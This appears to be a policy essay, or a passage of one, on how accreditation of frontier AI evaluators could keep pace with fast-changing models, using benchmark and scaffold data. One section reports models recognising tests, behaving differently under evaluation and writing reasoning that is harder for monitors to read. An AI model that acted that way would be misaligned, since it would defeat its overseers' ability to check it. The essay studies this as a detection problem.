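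NVLAP also changed how it writes these scopes. They now cite the relevant parts of the federal regulations and name the latest set of changes that NVLAP has verified, so a reader can see how current the accreditation is.

This is a useful model for evaluators because it requires no visit before the update and keeps the accreditation body involved. It may still be slow. The bulletin sets no deadline for the document review, and NVLAP issued the bulletin more than eight months after the latest rule changes and 27 months after the earliest.

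The health-software laboratories also have an advantage over evaluators, because the government publishes the test procedures, tools and data. A laboratory declares only that it can run a test somebody else designed, while an evaluator with its own new test would also be vouching for the design. The NVLAP route would therefore work best if a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute published tests for evaluators to adopt.

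### Where flexibility falls short

The restriction to known techniques is the most serious weakness in the profession's case. Accreditation bodies can fairly reply that more than half of the Anthropic and Google releases counted earlier were minor variants, which need no new technique. That reply is less convincing for major new models, because evaluators are most likely to need unfamiliar techniques to test them, and governments and customers most want results they can trust when these models are released.

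New evaluators may also struggle to get a flexible scope. EA tells accreditation bodies to consider how well they know the work, and warns that the competence needed for new and emerging activities "may not yet be fully known". In the United States, ANAB requires a laboratory to have kept its accreditation for at least one full cycle first, according to ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation*. An evaluator that began with a fixed scope could therefore wait years for the flexibility meant to keep its credentials current.

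The waiting periods are national choices, however, and EA sets no minimum. FINAS's *Rules for Accredited Scopes* (2024) explains that the Finnish accreditation body developed flexible scopes mainly for organisations whose work changes rapidly. Evaluators fit that description, but FINAS also requires evidence of maturity and excludes techniques that are entirely new.

Customers may have trouble telling which methods assessors have checked. Swedac, the Swedish accreditation body, warns in *Accreditation with flexible scope* that the scope on its website does not always match the one the laboratory presents. A customer can ask the laboratory for its current list, and UKAS requires reports to state when a result falls under the flexible scope. But EA does not require the list to show which methods assessors have examined, and its members must treat reports under flexible and fixed scopes as equally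 reliable. Accreditation bodies could largely solve this by requiring the list to include the date they last checked each method.

Errors are harder to fix when they are found late. If the accreditation body visits every two years, an evaluator that introduces a flawed test a month after one visit could use it for 23 months before the next. Even then, UKAS looks at only a sample of the changes, whereas FINAS always reviews them. If UKAS finds that a laboratory has lost control of its flexible scope, it can withdraw the flexibility or suspend the whole accreditation, and the laboratory must write to every customer directly affected. A developer might receive that letter long after relying on the test to release a frontier model.

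UKAS can ask for the records of the first changes a laboratory makes under a new flexible scope without waiting for the next visit, and it can ask for the records of any later change at any time. An accreditation body could use the same power to review every new frontier test within weeks of its introduction, if it had assessors who understood the tests well enough to find any flaws.

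## The case for short-lived approvals and continuous review

Accreditation bodies could catch errors sooner with shorter approvals, such as Singapore's, which expire after 12 months. A more ambitious plan ties each approval to stated conditions, so that it lapses whenever those conditions change.

Quarterly checks would keep an accreditation current even if testing methods stayed useful for only six months. The hard parts are deciding which changes should end an approval early and finding people to do the extra reviews.

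### Matching reviews to the pace of change

Brundage and colleagues have worked out this approach in some detail for audits of AI developers. They sort the things an auditor examines by how quickly each one changes.

| Pace of change | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Governance, safety culture, security, incident response | In depth, every six or twelve months |
| In steps | Training runs, releases, incidents | When the event happens |
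| Constant | The model's behaviour, its configuration, how people use it | Automated monitoring |

Auditors would list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons because a filter blocks the relevant questions. In May the developer loosens the filter to reduce false alarms. The March finding was correct, but one of its conditions no longer holds. What the paper calls live certification would flag or downgrade the finding until somebody reviewed it. A simpler option is to give every finding an expiry date.

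Both parts of the idea have precedents. Companies with information security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation that stops meeting the requirements must apply to amend its approval. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI systems may change far more often than products in other regulated industries, and that a model's behaviour can shift gradually.

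Most of the automated monitoring does not exist yet. The paper grades audits by four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Certificates that downgrade automatically appear only at level 3. The paper, published in January 2026, judged that level very difficult at the time but possibly feasible by early 2027 with enough investment. Until then, developers could have periodic and event-triggered reviews with limited monitoring in between.

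### Why findings expire faster than competence

A new model can make an audit finding obsolete in a day, but the auditor's accreditation needs review only if testing that model requires skills that assessors have not examined.

The scheme was designed for findings, so the last column below is an extrapolation to evaluators.

| Part of the scheme | Finding about a developer | Accreditation of an evaluator |
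|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Model version, safety settings, route to users | Key staff, validated techniques, equipment |
| Events that trigger a review | Release, further training, incident | Loss of key staff, new technique, serious missed capability |
| Periodic review | Governance, safety culture | Independence, records, process for validating methods |
| Automated monitoring | Behaviour and configuration | No close counterpart |
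| Result of a failed condition | Finding flagged or downgraded | Affected part of the scope suspended |

Event-triggered review carries over well, because accreditation bodies can already make extra assessments after a significant change. The new part would be a list of events, agreed in advance, with automatic consequences. For example, if the only two people at an evaluator who knew how to train models further left, the evaluator would lose its accreditation for that technique until it replaced them.

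A missed capability is the most informative trigger in the table. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a certain attack and another team gets the same model to do it a month later, the accreditation body has new evidence about the evaluator's competence. One miss proves little, because the second team may have had more time or a better scaffold, but it is a better reason for a visit than the passing of a year.

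### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme whose foundation tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialist endorsements might cover fields such as capability evaluation, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Organisations could qualify based on their credentialed staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited audit work, such as technical analysis, which would help the field train newcomers.

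Separate endorsements for each domain would suit a field in which some areas change faster than others. An accreditation body could require cyber evaluators to requalify after a major change in AI agents while leaving biosecurity endorsements in place.

The other institution is an oversight board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of US public companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards and inspects auditors' work. It could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation or refer serious violations for enforcement. The government would give final approval to its standards, which adds legitimacy but could also bring back some of the delay the proposal is meant to avoid.

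The plan is much clearer about withdrawal than renewal. Its recommendation for an accreditation programme sets no renewal period, although the bar for competence is meant to rise over time. Without renewal, a higher bar would apply only to newcomers, so the programme would need either an expiry date for each accreditation or a rule that existing holders must meet new requirements.

A second proposal came in September 2026 from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that developers could not pick their own. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The memo opens with four recommendations, which include minimum benchmarks for accreditation but no renewal period or grounds for withdrawal.

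Control over assignments might matter more than short-lived approvals or continuous review. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors and doubted one auditor's newest cyber methods could give the next cyber audit to another, without waiting for an expiry date or a disciplinary hearing. But it would need to know which auditors were falling behind, and it would have no authority over a developer that never opted in.

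### Quarterly retesting under AIUC-1

A commercial scheme, AIUC-1, already retests AI products several times a year. It is a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, named after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, began to offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an examination in which accountants report on a company's controls over matters such as data security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the combination joins established assurance practices to technical tests of agents, which are retested every quarter as risks evolve.

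Quarterly retesting keeps the finding current. If a company swaps the model inside its customer service agent in February, a test in April should reveal any new weakness. But retesting will catch a weakness to a newly invented attack only if somebody has added that attack to the tests.

Auditors are themselves accredited under AIUC-1, and that accreditation can be provisional. The audit firm Sensiba announced provisional accreditation while its witness audit was still under way, with full accreditation to follow. The security firm Coalfire has also announced provisional status. Provisional status lets auditors enter a new market sooner than ordinary accreditation would, but it also lets some of them work before anyone has finished checking them.

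AIUC-1 is a weak guide to frontier testing because it covers agents that businesses use, not new models' most dangerous capabilities. It does show that auditors and their customers will accept a quarterly timetable when the tests are standardised enough to repeat. Two people who co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues work at AIUC, and others work for organisations that evaluate frontier models, so some of the people promoting frequent review would be paid to do it.

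### What frequent review would cost

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. At those prices, a full audit of each of Anthropic's six or so top-of-the-range launches in the year to November 2026 would have cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million at level 1 and at least $6 million at level 2. These figures are at the upper end for a triggered review, because it could examine only what had changed. A frontier developer could afford them, but evaluators may find it harder to supply the staff, particularly when releases come in bursts.

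Reassessing the evaluators would take up the time of accreditation assessors, who are scarce too. At the rates in the Malaysian guidance for small certification bodies, a document review and office assessment every quarter would take 22 to 36 assessor days a year for each organisation, not counting any witnessing. An accreditation body with three assessors who understood frontier testing could reassess a few evaluators every quarter, but probably not dozens.

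Frequent triggers could also leave developers without a valid finding for much of the year. If a developer makes *n* material changes a year and each review takes *r* weeks after the change, the finding is suspended for *nr*/52 of the year, as long as the reviews do not overlap. With six changes and three-week reviews, the finding would be suspended about 35% of the time. If all 12 of Anthropic's launches counted as material changes, that would rise to 69%. Customers would soon ignore a warning that showed most of the time.

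Reviewing each change before it takes effect would remove the gap, but the developer would have to give evaluators early access or delay the release. Brundage and colleagues ask companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, and they also warn auditors against reacting too readily.

AI auditors have no agreed threshold for how large a change must be to trigger a review, though financial auditors have thresholds for what is material. A threshold based on capability scores would miss a loosened safety filter, while one that covered every change to the system would also catch hundreds of trivial edits. A developer could also split a large change into several small ones, each below the threshold, so any workable rule would have to count all the changes since the last review together.

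A similar problem would arise with evaluators. A new scaffold could be a routine upgrade or a new technique, and existing accreditation rules already differ on which it is. Automatic consequences would make that classification matter more, and might give evaluators a reason to call every change routine.

Continuous work can also weaken an auditor's independence. Other professions often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator could easily exceed that share with one contract, especially at levels 3 and 4, which could cost several million dollars a year. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would therefore require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. The clearinghouse's pooled fees might serve that purpose.

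### The White House accord and its deadline

Developers have already promised to hire outside auditors, though none of these bodies exists yet. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord on what it calls super intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

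The accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they could start a month before there are internal standards to audit against.

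Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord also does not define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commercial auditor calls for rules, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Although both writers would gain from such rules, and Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, their description of the gap is fair.

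No accreditation appears to exist yet for dangerous-capability testing, so requiring it would not have closed the gap in time. The deadlines were announced four weeks before the end of the year, and a strict rule would have left the companies with nobody to hire. The companies could at least publish their auditors' qualifications, commercial ties and scope of work, much of which Desai wants assessors to disclose anyway.

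### Evaluators with the access of employees

Anthropic had started to bring in evaluators before the deadlines appeared. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

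Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise in frontier models and in how evaluations go wrong. It also says they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet them.

The work produced public results three weeks after the announcement. METR, which had no accreditation, examined private evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed.

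A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much depends on the host's consent. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that material.

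Researchers and evaluators had tried to set terms for such arrangements a month earlier. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked frontier companies to meet at least five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings. They have no other significant business with the company.
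- **Several evaluators.** The company brings in organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for limited reasons and within a time limit.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report should not cost evaluators their funding or expose them to a lawsuit.
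- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The letter requires deep technical expertise but no credential. However, the AI Evaluator Forum wants such conditions standardised and enforced, and cites AEF-1, a standard for the terms of an evaluation, as an early example. AEF-1 could later become part of an accreditation scheme, but fair terms do not show that the evaluator is good at testing.

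### Whether access should come before credentials

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to put access and disclosure first. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, is concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify. Evaluators should therefore behave like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as they can.

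Accrediting evaluators while they are still working out what good practice is could reward those who follow today's methods most closely. Several evaluators with deep access might try different methods, and their disagreements would show where the evidence was weak.

Publication could also serve part of the purpose of a credential. Cotra argues that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent if they can see the evidence and how the evaluators analysed it. These scientists would start checking with the next report rather than at the next accreditation visit.

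The redactions at Anthropic are a serious problem for this argument, because outsiders cannot judge an evaluator's reasoning if they cannot see most of the evidence it relied on. Accreditation exists for cases like this, where the people who rely on a result cannot check it. An accreditation body or oversight board with permission to read the full report could judge the work for them. Brundage and colleagues include this power at level 3, where the oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

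Access also depends on the developer's goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR discloses these ties, and its published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer, and accreditation alone would not resolve it, because an accredited evaluator would still need the developer's permission to gain access.

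Good evaluations may also change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some problems quietly or without giving credit, so 86% is an upper limit on how often they did nothing. Still, the figure suggests that access and credentials will achieve little unless somebody follows up. The Belfer Center recommends formal mechanisms for response and verification, which an oversight board could run more easily than a visiting evaluator.

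Having several evaluators is most useful when readers can tell how much weight to give each one. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a government official has no common measure of their competence, and counting how many evaluators take each side is a poor substitute. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, made a related point in comments reported by EconoTimes, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

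Embedded evaluators could help create that measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether auditors who receive the same evidence reach similar conclusions, which requires giving at least two evaluators the same deep access to one company. If Anthropic gave METR and another evaluator the same files and let both publish their conclusions, the results would be some of the first data an accreditation body could use to decide what competent frontier testing looks like. The two might agree and still be wrong because they share a blind spot, but a large disagreement would show assessors what to investigate.

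## Which parts of an evaluator's competence go out of date

Accreditation bodies assess several of an evaluator's skills together, but new models make some of them obsolete much sooner than others. The table gives a rough estimate of how soon each skill goes out of date.

| Part of competence | How fast it dates | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design and statistics | Over many years | Fair: official guidance has changed little since 2024 |
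| Record-keeping | Slowly, though there is more to record | Fair |
| Independence | New models don't affect it, but a new contract can end it | Inference only |
| Subject expertise | Over years, probably faster in cybersecurity | Mostly inference |
| Task sets | Often within months at the frontier | Strong: dated scores |
| Scaffolds | Sometimes with a single release | Good: controlled comparisons |
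| Elicitation skill | Particular techniques in months, the habit of trying several much later | Moderate |
| Detecting models that behave differently under test | Unknown, possibly within months | Weak |

### Skills that outlast the models

Experimental design has changed little in the past two years. In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) was already comparing models with human and machine baselines and checking automatic grading against human experts. It also kept elicitation tasks separate from those used for the final score. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises guidance for outside evaluators that a network of government institutes completed in July. The guidance covers defining what a test is for, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation in repeated rounds and keeping logs. Most of what staff learned about experimental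 design in 2024 would still apply. AISI belongs to the network, though, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Statistical knowledge goes out of date even more slowly. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks with a simulated customer. GPT-4o completed ten tasks with its best scaffold and six with its worst, a difference of 27 percentage points, but it attempted each task only once per scaffold. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 18 points, so a statistician who knew nothing about language models could point out that luck might explain the gap.

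Evaluators can be bad at recording what they tested, even though that skill hasn't gone out of date. *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4% of the papers it could read in full gave the date of testing. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies of AI models published in the year to July 2026, and only seven identified the exact version of a model they had tested. Iacono chose the 40 by hand, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Scientists have always had to record what they tested, but evaluators now also need to include the model's reasoning effort, its tools and any safeguard that rerouted queries.

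A single large contract can end an evaluator's independence, so the existing duty to report significant changes protects it better than a shorter accreditation cycle would.

There is little evidence on how quickly subject expertise goes out of date. Experts write the grading guides for open-ended questions and judge whether a model's advice would work in practice. The biology they rely on changes slowly, while attackers and defenders in cybersecurity find new techniques all the time. In both fields, an expert's sense of which tasks are hard for models probably goes out of date much faster than their knowledge of the subject.

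### How quickly task sets run out

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI reports scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

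Epoch AI revised the problems over time, so these figures are not all directly comparable. The last step is a direct comparison, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 83.0% on the same revised version. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has seen 28 of the 48 original problems, which might have helped its models. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those it had (25%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

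ARC-AGI-3 became saturated even faster. It is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a model must work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it on its blog on 25 March 2026, when frontier models scored under 1%. They were still below 1% on 1 May, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 2 September, a little over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

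The designers' expectations also went out of date. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the designers had expected before the launch that models would need many more moves than people, even in games the models could solve. But on the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

Neither test measures a dangerous capability, but a similar thing happened in cybersecurity. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen the older flaws, so it built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. On the new version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much the models remembered. Still, the test's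 design was as useful as before once OpenAI supplied new material.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of the top five models' scores on 60 text-based benchmarks with the noise expected from each test's size. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, meaning that they could no longer reliably separate the best models. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, and evaluators can choose to use these.

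A test that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for safety. If every frontier model scores 30% on a test of building weapons, the test can't rank them, but it may still show that none can complete the whole task. A score near 100% is less useful to an evaluator because it sets only a lower limit on the model's ability.

A score of 100% shows that a test is out of date, but it is little evidence about the competence of the people who built it, because a team with harder tasks in reserve would see the same score as a team with none. ARC Prize made two earlier versions of its test and plans a fourth for early 2027.

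### How much the setup can change a score

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much a scaffold can change a result. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The scores below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

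| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | No comparable score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

An evaluator that used only the standard setup in November would have understated GPT-6.2 Astra's best performance by about 30 points. It would also have ranked the models differently, because Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

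For GPT-6 Astra, a good setup mattered more than extra reasoning. On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off, and the runs cost less.

OpenAI had pointed to the problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

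ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface. Comparing scores from different setups can mislead. OpenAI's launch table for Astra put its 99.9%, from an adapted setup, beside the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which is still eight times Sol's score. For an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities, the adapted setup is usually the better guide, because a determined attacker would use whatever works.

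### Whether scaffold effects persist in newer models

Much of the research on scaffolds used models that are now old. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o on 300 software problems. Together, the scaffolds solved 184 problems. The best one solved 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. An evaluator who used only the best scaffold would therefore have missed 37 problems, a fifth of those GPT-4o could solve with at least one of the five. Similarly, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of another set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more.

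*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives some reason to think that better models depend less on their scaffolds. On coding tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% with different scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range covers fewer scaffolds, and scores that high have less room to vary. It also combines two models, so some of the spread may come from differences between the models.

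The best-controlled test, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), found no such general trend. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models from three developers on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a planner followed by an executor. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

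Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. On the easier questions, the weakest model's scores did vary most across scaffolds. On the harder ones, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, had the largest gap, at 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied by no more than 6 points at either difficulty level.

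The simple loop had a different web tool from the other scaffolds, so the tool may account for part of the gap. This matters little to an evaluator, who chooses the tools along with the rest of the scaffold. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. An evaluator looking for a model's best performance would turn it on, which might widen or narrow the gaps.

The results on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon partly answer the question, because they show gaps of 30 and 48 points on frontier models from late 2026. But sensitivity varies widely between tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It found 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, though the second estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be above 0.5. Starace cites a study with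 62,808 observations that found little difference on some safety tests when the question format stayed the same.

An evaluator can't assume that last year's best scaffold is still the best. In Starace's experiment, the team of planner, actor and rater beat the simple loop on harder questions for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Knowledge of which scaffold suits which model may be out of date after the next release. The habit of trying several scaffolds, which *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends for anyone measuring the underlying model, should stay useful much longer.

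According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its work on how long a task AI can complete, and did less tuning for the rest. It treated its published figures as reasonable lower limits. Repeating that effort for every major release would take up much of a small team's time.

### Detecting models that behave differently under test

The AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that somebody might manipulate future AI systems to fail particular tests. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators can try to catch this by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back or has recognised the test. This method depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning.

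OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. OpenAI thinks Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. In its tests, OpenAI explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, so the results don't show how often it would do so unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

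Two models are too few to estimate how quickly these detection methods go out of date. The methods still deserve early attention from assessors because their failures are hard to notice. An evaluator whose detection method has stopped working finds nothing suspicious and may report that the model behaved well. An outdated scaffold can fail in a way that is just as hard to notice, whereas a task set that has become too easy is obvious because scores approach 100%.

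### A simple model of decay

Suppose an evaluator has a collection of methods when assessors visit, and a constant proportion of those still working fails each month. If half have failed after a time *h*, the half-life, then the share still valid after time *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

and the average share valid over an interval of length *T* is

*h*(1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)) / (*T* ln 2).

If an evaluator's methods have a half-life of six months, half remain valid after six months and 25% after a year. An average of 54% are valid over that year. Over a four-year accreditation cycle, the average is 18% if none are replaced.

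| Half-life | Average over one year | Over two years | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54% | 34% | 18% |
| 12 months | 72% | 54% | 34% |
| 24 months | 85% | 72% | 54% |

Only the ratio of *T* to *h* matters, so doubling the life of the methods has the same effect as halving the interval between checks. A competent evaluator would replace methods as they failed, so its tests could stay current even as the share that assessors had examined fell along this curve. The figures are therefore most worrying for an evaluator with a fixed scope, whose accreditation doesn't cover the replacements.

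The six-month half-life is an assumption. Iacono uses "half-life" only as a metaphor and doesn't estimate a rate, because claims about AI go out of date at different speeds. A ranking of models can change after one release, while a finding about students' trust in AI may stay useful for years.

The benchmark data don't fit a single half-life either. If saturation counts as failure, the implied half-life is at most 30 months for the benchmarks under two years old that Akhtar and colleagues studied, and at least 53 months for those over five years old. The older group probably looks more durable because researchers drop saturated benchmarks and the study selected ones still in use. Six months may be too pessimistic for a typical public benchmark, although ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

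Tests also fail in groups, which the model does not account for. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported perfect or near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench at once. An evaluator that relied on similar tests might go months without losing any, then lose most of them in a day, so the average understates the risk just after a major release.

Evaluators could measure the half-life, *h*, from their own records. They would define failure, for example as the best model completing 95% of the tasks, or a new scaffold raising the score by more than ten points. They would then check every method against each major release and record when each method failed. They would also count the months of use from methods still working at the end, since leaving those methods out would make the half-life look too short. If the failure rate is constant, *h* is ln 2 times the total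 months of use, divided by the number of failures. For example, twenty methods with a total of 150 months of use and 12 failures would have a half-life of about 8.7 months.

The continuous leaderboard records that Akhtar and colleagues call for would supply much of the data for public benchmarks. For private tests, evaluators would need to pool their records and make separate estimates for task sets, scaffolds and elicitation techniques. DAkkS already considers how stable an activity is when it decides how often to check it, and it could use these estimates to put a figure on that stability.

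## Whether an evaluator's ability to adapt can be tested

The case for accrediting an evaluator whose methods keep changing depends on whether the evaluator can notice that a method no longer works, build and validate a new one, and retire the old one in time. A written procedure for changing methods is poor evidence of this ability to adapt, so assessors need observable evidence.

Some of the evidence should already be in the evaluator's records. Assessors could measure how long staff take to validate a method for a new model after getting access to it. They would also have to count models for which staff never produced a valid method, or an evaluator could improve its average by giving up on the hard ones. For methods that were dropped, assessors could check when staff first saw the method failing, when they last used it, and why they dropped it. A long delay between the first two dates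 is worrying, but a short list of retired methods may only mean that few methods failed that year.

Other evidence requires setting up a test. An accreditation body could give the evaluator an unfamiliar model and a deadline, or check whether a second evaluator with the same access reaches the same findings.

| Test | What it measures | Main cost | How an evaluator could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
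| Review of change records | How quickly and why staff changed methods | A few assessor days | Write the reasons afterwards |
| Surprise exercise | Best work on a new problem under a deadline | Weeks of the evaluator's time, plus a specially made model | Drop other work and use only the best staff |
| Blind proficiency rounds | Ordinary work | Staff to make and disguise the tests | Learn to spot them |
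| Re-performance of a finished evaluation | Whether another team gets the same result | Up to the cost of the original | Compare notes with the other team |

### Reviewing change records

Laboratory accreditors already ask for most of these records. Under ILAC's 2010 guideline, assessors must, at every surveillance visit, examine the methods that the laboratory has changed or introduced since the last one. The review takes little time, perhaps three assessor days a year based on the Malaysian guidance.

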